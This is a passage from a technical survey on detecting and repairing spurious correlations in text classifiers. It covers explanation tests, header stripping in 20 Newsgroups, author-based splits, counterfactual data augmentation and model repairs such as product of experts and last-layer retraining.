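Someone relying on explanations also needs them not to indicate faults that the model doesn't have. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests this by inserting a meaningless word, such as "peach", into 95% of the test sentences of one class after training is over. The word is added only to the test data, so the model could not have learned to associate it with the class, and an explanation that attributes a prediction to "peach" is likely to be wrong. The test covers methods that explain a trained model's outputs by the importance of its inputs.

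Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied both false alarms and missed faults in image tasks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and normal if fewer than 10% did. Pasting an NNTP-Posting-Host line into Christianity posts is the same kind of test.

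Attributions highlighted the tag when a model relied on it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the ideal explanation and unrelated images score near 0, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. But they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when a normal model was given images with the same tag, so they often highlighted the tag when the model wasn't using it. All four had trouble with the blur.

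The team also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some received a warning that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
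|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, which highlights pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which rates the influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions, which rank training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who hadn't been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. The first conclusion may be slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. But the spurious model's lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating could easily go into use.

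The study tested no counterfactual explanations and no text, so it is only indirect evidence about minimal sets. Deleting a word that the model ignores shouldn't change its output, so minimal sets should be less prone to the false alarms that attributions produced. An explanation for a text also shows the suspicious word itself, so readers don't have to interpret a highlighted patch as they do with an image. Neither advantage helps when readers don't recognize the word as suspicious, as when researchers accepted "sternlight" as sensible evidence of cryptography. A shortcut based on style or length is more like the blur, since there is no word to highlight.

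### Recent tests of counterfactual texts

Few studies have planted a shortcut in text and tested whether counterfactual explanations expose it. A test of UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's program, comes fairly close. The program rediscovered two shortcuts already documented in MNLI, reliance on shared words and reliance on negation. This is a useful check against known answers, but it can't show how many shortcuts UNMASK missed, because nobody has a full list of those in MNLI. UNMASK also used counterfactual edits only to confirm patterns that a language model had already proposed, and nobody had to find a fault by reading them.

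Recent user studies mostly assess the quality of the edited texts. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) used people's judgments to find which language models reliably judge whether an edit has changed a text's label. The result matters to developers who want to train on the edited texts, but it doesn't show whether the edits reveal what a classifier relies on.

In the user study for *iFlip*, participants rated edited news items, ten from each of three methods, for completeness, understandability and cohesiveness. Completeness meant that the edited text gave enough information to support the classifier's new answer. An edit that exposes a shortcut would score badly on completeness. For example, if changing only the reporter's name switched a classifier's answer from "Business" to "Sports", that would be a very clear sign of a fault. But participants would have to rate the edit as incomplete, because nothing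 in the text is about sports.

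## What should be changed in the data once a spurious word is found?

The simplest change is to delete the part of the text that the word comes from and retrain the classifier. For 20 Newsgroups, scikit-learn's loading function has an option, off by default, that deletes headers, signatures and quoted replies.

The posts had already been cleaned once. According to a loading script on Hugging Face, the version sorted by date, which scikit-learn uses, leaves out five header lines that identify the newsgroup: Xref, Newsgroups, Path, Followup-To and Date. This removed the obvious leaks, but lines like NNTP-Posting-Host remained.

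### Scores before and after stripping

The current scikit-learn manual page, *Real world datasets*, reports a test of a naive Bayes classifier on four groups: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. The score is F1 averaged over the four groups.

| Training posts | Test posts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0.882 |
| original | stripped | 0.773 |
| stripped | stripped | 0.770 |

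The first two rows show the same classifier and differ only in the test posts, so the 11 points it lost had come from text that the stripped posts lack. The manual advises everyone who evaluates classifiers on this collection to strip the posts, because the lower score is more realistic.

The harder test may also show differences between classifiers more clearly. According to the manual, the original posts contain so many clues that all classifiers do about equally well on them. On stripped posts from the same four groups, the eight kinds of classifier in scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* had accuracies between 70.0% and 77.9%.

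Retraining on stripped posts made almost no difference to the naive Bayes model. According to the manual, the model lost even more of its score, but a change of 0.003 is only about four of the 1,353 test posts. One likely reason is that naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own counts, so a heavy weight on "caltech" doesn't reduce the weight on "atheists". A support vector machine sets all its weights together, and cleaning the training posts did help the support vector machine that Ribeiro and colleagues tested on web pages.

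### What stripping costs

Not all of the lost points were undeserved, because stripping also removes text about the topic.

| Part removed | What this fixes | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Header | server lines, the sender's name and institution | the Subject line |
| Signature | names, addresses, slogans | a closing line that the filter mistakes for a signature |
| Quoted replies | names and addresses of other posters | the argument that the post is answering |

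The filter would keep only one of the nine lines in Jane Doe's invented post, "Atheists keep their promises too." It would remove six useless lines, but also the subject line and Smith's sentence about God and morality.

Stripping leaves some real posts with no text. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) stripped all 18,846 posts, and 515 ended up empty. *ISBC* (2026) also dropped posts with fewer than 20 characters left, which brought the total removed to 625 posts, or 3.3%.

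In one example, a naive Bayes classifier for all 20 groups correctly assigned a test post to atheism. The three words with the largest LIME attributions toward atheism were "Caused" (0.27), "Rice" (0.14) and "Genocide" (0.14). "Caused" and "Genocide" probably came from the Subject line. "Rice" looks like part of an address at Rice University, as does "owlnet", which counted against atheism (−0.09). After the data was stripped and the classifier retrained, it ranked Christianity first and Middle East politics second for the same post. The stripped post had so little text left that a person might not have recognized it as being about atheism either.

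A developer can avoid some of this loss by keeping the Subject line and deleting the rest of the header. But replies usually repeat the subject of the post they answer, so a classifier could learn to recognize a particular discussion. If posts from that discussion are in both the training and test sets, the held-out score will again be too high.

### Why one pass is not enough

Scikit-learn's example also lists the words with the largest average effect in a linear model, before and after stripping.

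| Group | Original posts | Stripped posts |
|---|---|---|
| alt.atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| comp.graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| sci.space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| talk.religion.misc | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

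"Keith" and "caltech" are gone from the atheism list, but deleting only the headers might not have removed them. In the example post, written by Jon Livesey, who worked at the computer company SGI, "caltech" appears only in the line that introduces a quotation from Keith Allan Schneider. Every reply to Schneider could contain his name and address in the same way.

The new atheism list also seems to contain spurious words. "Don" is probably the first half of "don't", and people use "say" and "post" when they argue online. The model may now be recognizing a style of debate, which would be little help in classifying an essay about atheism.

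When two clues point to the same class, removing one and retraining usually makes the classifier rely more on the other. This is why Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used the names of frequent posters after the headers were removed. Explanations of the old model can't reveal this change, so the developer has to generate new ones from the retrained model after each round of cleaning.

The filter also misses some signatures. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) used scikit-learn's option and still found groups of words that identified individual authors perfectly. The filter looks for a single line at the end, set apart by a blank line or dashes, and many signatures don't fit that pattern. One author, Gordon Banks, ended his posts with a quotation that begins "Skepticism is the chastity of the intellect". In an explanation, "skepticism" and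 "intellect" would look like sensible evidence of a post about atheism, so a developer could easily miss that they came from a signature.

Cleaning therefore works as a cycle:

1. Train the classifier and find explanations for a few hundred documents.
2. Trace each suspicious word back to the documents and find out how it got there.
3. Remove the part of the text that it comes from, or the word itself if it has no fixed place.
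4. Retrain, and find new explanations.

The cycle of finding and deleting spurious words could continue indefinitely, because some remaining word will always be the least convincing. A developer can decide when to stop by measuring accuracy on documents from outside the collection. Once that accuracy stops rising, further deletions are pointless or harmful. The developer then needs a separate set of documents for the final measurement.

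### Crowd workers as cleaners

Ribeiro and colleagues tested such a cycle with workers on Mechanical Turk. They started with the support vector machine that was right on only 57.3% of outside web pages. Each worker saw ten posts, each with a LIME explanation of ten words, and marked the words that the next classifier shouldn't use. The workers didn't know about the outside web pages.

| Round | Workers | What they saw | New classifiers |
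|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | the original classifier | 10 |
| 2 | 5 for each classifier from round 1 | explanations of that classifier | 50 |
| 3 | 5 for each classifier from round 2 | explanations of that classifier | 250 |

Each of the 250 final classifiers came from a sequence of three workers. A worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so a sequence took just under 11 minutes of human work, not counting retraining time.

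Average accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers removed words. It rose more with posts chosen by submodular pick, the algorithm that looks for posts with varied explanations, than with random posts. Workers removed an average of 200 words per path with submodular pick and 157 with random posts, presumably because random posts show the same words more often.

Of those 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers, and 68 were selected by all of them. The classifiers' accuracies also grew closer together from round to round. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the workers were converging on similar, correct models.

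A path shows at most 300 different words (three rounds of 100), so the workers rejected at least two thirds of what they saw. Either the classifier depended mostly on irrelevant words or the workers deleted generously. They may also have removed some useful words, and the rise in accuracy shows only that the deletions helped more than they hurt. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't compare the result with stripping the headers, signatures and quotes, which takes no human judgment once the option exists.

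The study used LIME, and minimal sets would show workers fewer words. SEDC's newsgroup explanations averaged two or three words, so ten posts with one explanation each would show at most about 30 words per round. Workers would have to see several explanations per post or many more posts to remove 200 words in three rounds.

### Words that are spurious in only one class

The workers' deletions removed a word wherever it occurred, which is fairly safe with two newsgroups about religion but riskier with 20. Scikit-learn's older manual page lists "toronto" and "henry" among the ten most informative words for the space group. They probably come from the name and address of Henry Spencer, a frequent poster at the University of Toronto. Deleting "toronto" from the vocabulary would fix the space group but take a useful word away from the hockey group, where it is a team's name.

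"Nasa" can be both spurious and meaningful within a single group, because it is part of the addresses of people who work at NASA and NASA is also a topic of many posts about space. In scikit-learn's example, the word remained among the top five for space after stripping, so it evidently carries information in the body of the posts too.

It is therefore safer to delete the parts of a message where a word is spurious than to delete the word everywhere. Removing the header and signature gets rid of "toronto" in an address but keeps it in a sentence about a hockey game. The developer has to do this before the software turns the text into a bag of words. The developer could also keep the header but rename its words, so that "toronto" in an address becomes "header_toronto" and gets its own weight. This would suit a spam filter, where parts of the header can be legitimate evidence.

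### Collecting documents that break the correlation

Some words can't be deleted because the classifier needs them. Martens and Provost found that the word "bikini" contributed to an adult page being classified as non-adult. Treating the word this way is mostly reasonable, since the people who label pages don't usually consider swimsuit sites adult. But some adult pages mix nudes with pictures of celebrities in bikinis, and Martens and Provost suggest that the training set may have contained too few of them. If so, collecting more such pages would help the algorithm learn that "bikini" alone is weak evidence that a page is non-adult.

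For a header word, deleting the whole header line is much easier than balancing the data. Nearly half of the atheism posts in the training set contain "Posting", but only two Christianity posts do. To give both groups the same share, a developer would have to find about 550 more Christianity posts with the word, nearly doubling the size of that group, or discard about 230 of the 480 atheism posts. Either change would balance only the words on that header line, and a classifier could still identify the group from the names of frequent posters.

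### Correcting labels

When a classifier mistakes adult pages for harmless ones, Martens and Provost also suggest using the words in the explanations to decide which labels to review. If an obviously adult word counts as evidence that a page is harmless, some training pages containing it may be mislabeled.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets, including 20 Newsgroups. Their method, confident learning, has a classifier predict the class of each document without having trained on that document. It uses the predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many documents, starting with those where the classifier most strongly favors another class over the given label. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged newsgroup post, and the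 researchers counted its label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

The method flagged 93 of the 7,532 test posts, and the workers' answers confirmed 82 as errors, about 1.1% of the test set. Only 22 of these had a clear replacement label. In 12 cases most workers thought both groups fit, in five most thought neither did, and in the other 43 no answer had a majority.

Such disagreement isn't surprising, because the label records where someone posted a message, not what it is about. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) points out that a post sent to one group may suit another equally well, for example when its author didn't know the other group existed. A developer who wants labels for topics may do better to merge overlapping groups, such as the two for IBM and Macintosh hardware, than to correct posts one by one.

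The header problem should be fixed before a classifier is used to flag mislabeled posts. A classifier that relies on headers will tend to flag posts whose headers are unusual for their group, such as the two Christianity posts with "Posting". Human reviewers can reject these false alarms, but a program that automatically relabeled flagged posts would make the correlation between "Posting" and the group label perfect.

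Searching for identical texts with different labels can reveal some label problems without a classifier. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) did this for two collections of purchase records, where the task is to sort items into categories. In one, 40% of the records were in conflict even at the broadest category level. No classifier that sees only the item's text could exceed 89.2% accuracy there, so a higher score would be suspicious.

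### Splitting by author, source or date

The changes so far affect what the classifier learns. We can also change what its test score measures by dividing the documents differently into training and test sets. If a clue such as an author's name appears in both sets, using it raises the classifier's test score.

In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) counted 8,644 sender addresses in 20 Newsgroups. The 3% with ten or more posts accounted for 27% of all posts. If a random 60% of posts go into the training set and the rest into the test set, a sender with ten posts has a 99.4% chance of appearing in both.

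The usual remedy is to assign whole authors to one side. In this invented example, six people have written three posts each.

| Author | Group | Random split by post | Split by author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | atheism | 2 training, 1 test | 3 training |
| Ben | atheism | 2 training, 1 test | 3 training |
| Cara | atheism | 2 training, 1 test | 3 test |
| Dev | Christianity | 2 training, 1 test | 3 training |
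| Eli | Christianity | 2 training, 1 test | 3 training |
| Fay | Christianity | 2 training, 1 test | 3 test |

Both splits have 12 training posts and six test posts. Suppose one classifier has learned only which names belong to which group and predicts "Christianity" for any other name. It gets all six test posts right in the split by post. In the split by author, Cara and Fay aren't in the training data, so it gets Fay's three posts right by luck and Cara's three wrong. A second classifier that uses only topic words and is right about two posts in three would get about four of six right in either split, so it would score higher than the first classifier only in the split by author.

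Splitting by author can still leave spurious words in both the training and test sets. If Cara's test messages quote Ann, Ann's name appears in the test set, so the developer should also strip quotes or keep whole discussions together. Someone who posts from two addresses looks like two authors and can end up in both sets. "Posting" will still appear in both, because servers add the line containing it to the messages of many authors.

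The same principle applies to any kind of group. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of how to identify who wrote a Romanian text, allows each source text to contribute to only one of the training, validation and test sets. It assigns long works to a set before dividing them into pieces, so that pieces of the same book can't end up in both training and test data. In the purchase records, about 61% of test items had text that also occurred in training after a random split, and none did after a grouped split.

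If the spurious word comes from the source of the text, the developer needs to keep all texts from some sources out of the training data and use them for testing. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) warns that a classifier's score can be too high if the same news sites supply both training and test articles. It recommends splitting the data by site and by date, and checking the most salient words for signs of bias. A split by date mainly tests whether the classifier works on new events and new writers.

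In 20 Newsgroups, holding out a source can be impossible. If every post to the Christianity group passed through the moderator's computer at Rutgers, no way of splitting the posts would separate the group from its source. The developer then needs documents from elsewhere, such as the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues collected.

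## How can the model itself be repaired?

Better data can't fix every shortcut, so a developer may also have to change how the classifier learns from the text or change its weights after training. The most direct methods train the classifier not to use words that someone has marked as bad reasons.

### Penalizing reliance on marked words

A learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss is normally high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term that is high when the model relies on marked features. (Andrew Ross, the first of the three, is not the Ross who developed MiCE.) Their loss is

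L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [ A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (Σ_k log p_nk) ]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the usual classification loss, where p_nk is the probability that the model gives class k for document n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, x_nd is the value of word d in document n, and A_nd is 1 if someone has marked that word as irrelevant in that document and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities change when the word's value changes slightly. The third term is a common penalty on large parameters θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

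For a two-class logistic regression, the derivative is β(1 − 2p), where β is the word's weight and p is the predicted probability of atheism. If "Posting" has a weight of 1.5 and p is 0.9, marking it adds 1.5² × 0.8² = 1.44 to the sum. Halving the weight would cut this to 0.36, so training shifts weight from "Posting" to unmarked words. But the penalty also disappears at p = 0.5. If λ₁ is too large, training can reduce the penalty by pushing every prediction toward 0.5, and Ross and colleagues found that such models do no better than guessing.

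They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, and report that being off by a factor of ten makes little difference. They advise against choosing λ₁ by accuracy on validation data that contain the same spurious feature. A λ₁ close to zero would score best on such data, because relying on the feature still improves accuracy there.

Each mark applies to one document, so a developer could mark "toronto" in posts about space and leave it unmarked in posts about hockey. The developer doesn't have to mark every document. In an artificial image problem with two equally valid rules, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch a network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included some of the marked images.

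Ross and colleagues trained a small neural network on the atheism and Christianity posts, reaching 94% accuracy, and compared its derivatives with LIME's attributions. The two methods agreed on the main words, including "edu" as evidence of atheism. The derivatives took about half a millisecond per post, against 2.6 seconds for LIME, and also covered words that a post didn't contain. Ross and colleagues didn't use these posts to test the penalty on marked words.

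They then had a program mark the words with the largest derivatives, train a new network with the penalty, mark that network's top words too, and repeat. The important words changed from one network to the next but remained mostly intuitive. Accuracy on the training posts mostly stayed high, while test accuracy was unstable. There are evidently many ways to tell these two groups apart, so penalizing one set of words leaves the network many others to use, both good and bad.

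The evidence that the penalty removes a known shortcut comes from images and tables of numbers. In one test, images of handwritten digits had a gray patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 55% of the test images correctly. With the penalty and the patches marked, accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for that kind of network on digits without patches.

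However, a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. A network's output could change sharply when "Posting" is deleted but hardly at all when the word's tf-idf value moves from 0.20 to 0.21. A low penalty therefore does not prove that deleting the word has no effect.

### Adding documents that contradict the shortcut

CAIPI, the method in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), turns the user's marks into new training documents and works with any learning algorithm. It builds on active learning, in which the program selects documents for a person to label.

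1. The program picks an unlabeled document, usually one that the current model is unsure about.
2. It shows the user the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects it. If it is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the irrelevant words in the explanation.
4. For each marked word, the program makes one or more copies of the document with that word changed and the label kept.
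5. It adds the document and its copies to the training set and retrains the model.

Teso and Kersting explain the effect with a linear classifier. If two copies differ in only one word and both lie exactly on the edge of their class's region, they have the same score, so that word's weight must be zero.

Whether the repair works depends on which copies the program adds. Of the 233 training posts that contain "Posting", about 231 are about atheism. Suppose a user marks the word in all of these atheism posts, and the program adds a copy of each without it. The copies teach the model to recognize these posts by other words, but the presence of "Posting" is still excellent evidence that a post is about atheism, because the original posts remain in the training set. To remove the correlation, the program would also have to add "Posting" to copies of Christianity posts.

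Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on the same two newsgroups with a simulated user. They first removed headers and footers, so the experiment doesn't test whether CAIPI can repair a header shortcut. A feature-selection program chose about a fifth of the words as relevant. With corrections, the model's explanations contained more of these words and fewer of the others throughout training. If the program favored words that correlate with the label, as is usual, it may even have counted the names of frequent posters as relevant.

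A test on photographs of clothing gives a clearer result. The photographs had patches like those on the digits, planted as a shortcut. The network's accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy per training image. With more copies, it passed the 85% achieved with Ross and colleagues' penalty. On a different problem, corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine but a strong effect on a version that favors using few features. Even a correct correction may therefore barely change what some kinds of model learn.

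### Switching off learned features

A neural network computes its own features from the words, so the developer may be able to switch off any features that respond to a shortcut. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) do this in *FIND* with convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Their networks had 30 features, each responding to certain phrases of two, three or four words.

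FIND shows people a word cloud of the phrases that activate a feature most strongly. Ten Mechanical Turk workers say which class the phrases suggest, or that they could belong to either. If the majority's answer differs from the class that the feature supports in the network, FIND switches the feature off. The network's output becomes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b),

where f is the list of feature values, W holds the weights from features to classes, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with W entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero cuts its connection to every class. FIND then retrains the remaining weights in W on the original training data and leaves the features themselves alone.

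For atheism and Christianity, the workers' answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 scores below are averaged over the two classes and over three networks. The web pages come from the study by Ribeiro and colleagues.

| | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.853 | 0.731 |
| After | 0.828 | 0.799 |

The repaired networks lost 2.5 points inside the collection but gained 6.8 points outside it. The F1 score for atheism pages alone rose by about 15 points. Many of the prominent words for atheism in the original networks were people's names, including "Keith" and "Schneider". These belong to one person, whose name and address also appeared among other classifiers' top words.

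Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias in a classifier of abusive posts, which tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. The crowd workers' choices of which features to switch off made the bias worse. They had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention a gender. A single annotator then switched off every feature that involved gender words, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced the bias on three of four measures, but it lowered F1 by 4 points on posts from the same collection and by 1 point on comments from another.

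The same problem would arise if one feature responded to both "Keith" and "atheists", since switching it off would remove good evidence along with bad. The method also takes much more work for larger networks. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and someone would have to inspect a word cloud for each.

### Training on counterfactual texts

The methods so far specify what the model should ignore. Another approach is to train it on pairs of texts that differ only in the words that should decide the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had Mechanical Turk workers edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, then trained on both the originals and the edited versions.

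*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses reviews of Kindle books to explain why adding counterfactuals to the training data should help. Free books got many bad reviews, so the classifier treated "free" as negative. One review reads "This was a free book that sounded boring to me." Changing "boring" to "interesting" makes a positive review that still contains "free". If every review had such a counterpart, "free" would occur equally often in both classes and would not help the classifier distinguish them.

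They automated the editing in four steps.

1. Train a classifier and list the words with large weights.
2. For each word, look for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one listed word in each, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". If there is a close enough match, treat the word as a real reason for the label.
3. Replace every such word in the training texts with an antonym from a dictionary, and reverse the label.
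4. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts.

Step 2 selected 32 words for film reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of those choices. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on full-length film reviews and on single sentences from Kindle reviews. People wrote all the edited test texts.

| Edited texts added to training | Films, original tests | Films, edited tests | Kindle, original tests | Kindle, edited tests |
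|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| automatic, words chosen by program | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| automatic, words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| human edits | 81.8% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

Training with human edits raised accuracy on the edited film reviews by 25 points without lowering accuracy on the originals. But the same project produced the edits for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning which words its workers tended to change, and that might not help on reviews from another site.

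The automatic edits always lowered accuracy on the original tests, by up to 13.6 points for Kindle. Wang and Culotta attribute the losses to spurious words that still help on the original tests. Clumsy substitutions may also have contributed, since the program picked an antonym at random when a word had several.

Nitish Joshi and He He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), argue that training on edited texts can help little, or even hurt, when the model is used on texts from other sources. Edited texts teach a model to use the words that the editors changed, but can also teach it to ignore equally good evidence that they left alone, for the same reason that the method works on the word "free".

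Suppose 100 negative reviews contain both "boring" and "badly written", and an editor makes a copy of each, changing only "boring" to "interesting". The copies are labelled positive, although a review that calls a book interesting and badly written is mixed at best. "Badly written" now occurs in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so it no longer helps predict the label. The retrained classifier may then misclassify a new review whose only criticism is that the book is badly written, which the original classifier would have got right. Editors can also strengthen a shortcut. If they usually create contradictions by adding "not", then "not" becomes an even better predictor of contradiction.

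The film results fit this account. When Wang and Culotta used 282 words chosen by people instead of the 32 chosen by the program, each edit changed more of the relevant words, and accuracy rose on both kinds of test. The Kindle results fit less well, because accuracy on the original sentences fell sharply with the longer list.

Topics rarely have antonyms, but for the newsgroups an editor could rewrite the body of each atheism post as a Christian's message, and each Christian post as an atheist's, while keeping every header. With originals and rewrites combined, each class would have 1,079 training posts, 233 of them with "Posting", so the word would carry no information about the class. The editor would have to rewrite the whole argument, because changing only "atheists" to "Christians" would produce confused posts and teach the classifier that the rest of the argument doesn't matter.

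### Giving rare combinations more influence

A developer can give more influence to existing texts in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, instead of writing new ones. The developer first divides the training set into groups by label and by whether the shortcut is present. For example, the atheism and Christianity posts form four groups, depending on their label and whether they contain "Posting".

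In last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, the developer retrains only the final layer of a neural network, using the same number of documents from each group. The method is based on the assumption that the earlier layers have already learned useful features and the last layer just gives the shortcut too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. Only two Christianity posts contain "Posting", so the set would have only eight posts, two from each of the four groups, which is far too few unless the developer pasted header lines into more Christianity posts.

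Product of experts keeps all the documents. The developer first trains a small model whose only input is the shortcut. During training of the main model, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. It then adjusts the main model to improve the combined prediction. If the shortcut already gives the right answer for a document, the main model learns little from it. After training, the developer discards the small model.

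The next table shows the first training step for a main model that starts at 50% for every post. The small model's probabilities are the class shares among posts with and without "Posting". The last column, one minus the combined probability of the correct label, determines how strongly a post changes the main model's score. It would be 0.50 for every post in ordinary training.

| Group | Posts | Small model's probability for the correct label | Effect of each post |
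|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism, with "Posting" | 231 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Atheism, without | 249 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Christianity, with "Posting" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Christianity, without | 597 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The 231 atheism posts that contain "Posting" have a combined effect of about 2, the same as the two Christianity posts that contain it. These effects cancel out, so at this point nothing pushes the main model to give the word any weight. But the result depends heavily on the two Christianity posts, and any unusual words in them also gain influence.

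Ravuru and Srivastava compared such repairs using the patterns that UNMASK had confirmed as shortcuts. Because each pattern is a line of code, a program could assign the training texts to groups without human labels. For sentence pairs, they trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a dataset where shared words are a misleading clue. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences use the same words.

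Without repair, BERT's accuracy on HANS was about 52.4%, little better than guessing between two answers. Product of experts, with extra weight for texts from rare groups, raised it by 12.58 points to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most 1.2 points. The results varied a lot across the three training runs (standard deviation 4.4 points). RoBERTa's accuracy started at 74.5% and rose by only 4.1 points. Last-layer retraining did not improve BERT's HANS accuracy by a comparable amount, and it lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points.

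The ranking was reversed for toxic comments. The measure here was worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups defined by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, it mentioned.

| Repair | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| Product of experts | 65.96% | 64.88% |
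| Product of experts with group weights | 64.66% | 61.81% |

Last-layer retraining clearly worked best, and it lowered BERT's average accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Its result was close to the 70.1% reached in an earlier study that used human-labeled groups. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that it fails on sentence pairs because retraining the last layer can't undo patterns that involve word order and affect three classes at once. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that a repair method that worked on one task will work on another.

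The patterns for toxic comments included insults such as "idiot", which are legitimate evidence of toxicity. Balancing the groups for such a pattern pushes the classifier to give it less weight, so a person should check the list of patterns before the repair.

A more drastic repair erases the shortcut from the numbers inside the network. LEACE, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, removes the directions that a linear model could use to predict whether a pattern is present, much as Lemberger and Saillenfest isolate the part of the vector related to a property. This lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, and its accuracy on SNLI, which it hadn't trained on, from 80.1% to 62.6%. Accuracy probably fell because sentences that follow from each other do tend to share words, so the erased directions also held useful information. RoBERTa lost only two points on SNLI.

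### How the methods compare on images

The broadest recent comparison is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). It uses five image datasets, four of them in two versions, which makes nine tests. Each of these eight versions had 800 training images, only eight of which contained the rarest combination of class and shortcut.

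They compared five repairs, including last-layer retraining, group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and two methods that estimate the direction of the shortcut inside the network. One of these two removes that direction from the network's activations. The other, RR-ClArC, penalizes the network's sensitivity to it, like the loss of Ross and colleagues but applied to activations instead of the input.

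The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, comes closest to using counterfactual explanations directly. A program alters each training image until the classifier's answer changes, and an expert judges whether the correct class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. A developer could do the same for text with SEDC. If deleting "Posting" and "Host" changes the classifier's answer but the post is still plainly about atheism, the shortened post becomes a new training example labeled "atheism".

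The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut in four of the nine tests.

| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Direction removed | Direction penalized | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
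| Cancer in tissue; hospital's color tint | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of egg follicles; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The counterfactual method came first in six of the nine tests, but this may overstate its advantage. Bender is one of its developers, and the "expert" was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which gave this method information that the others didn't get. The method also didn't help with the tissue images in the third row, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

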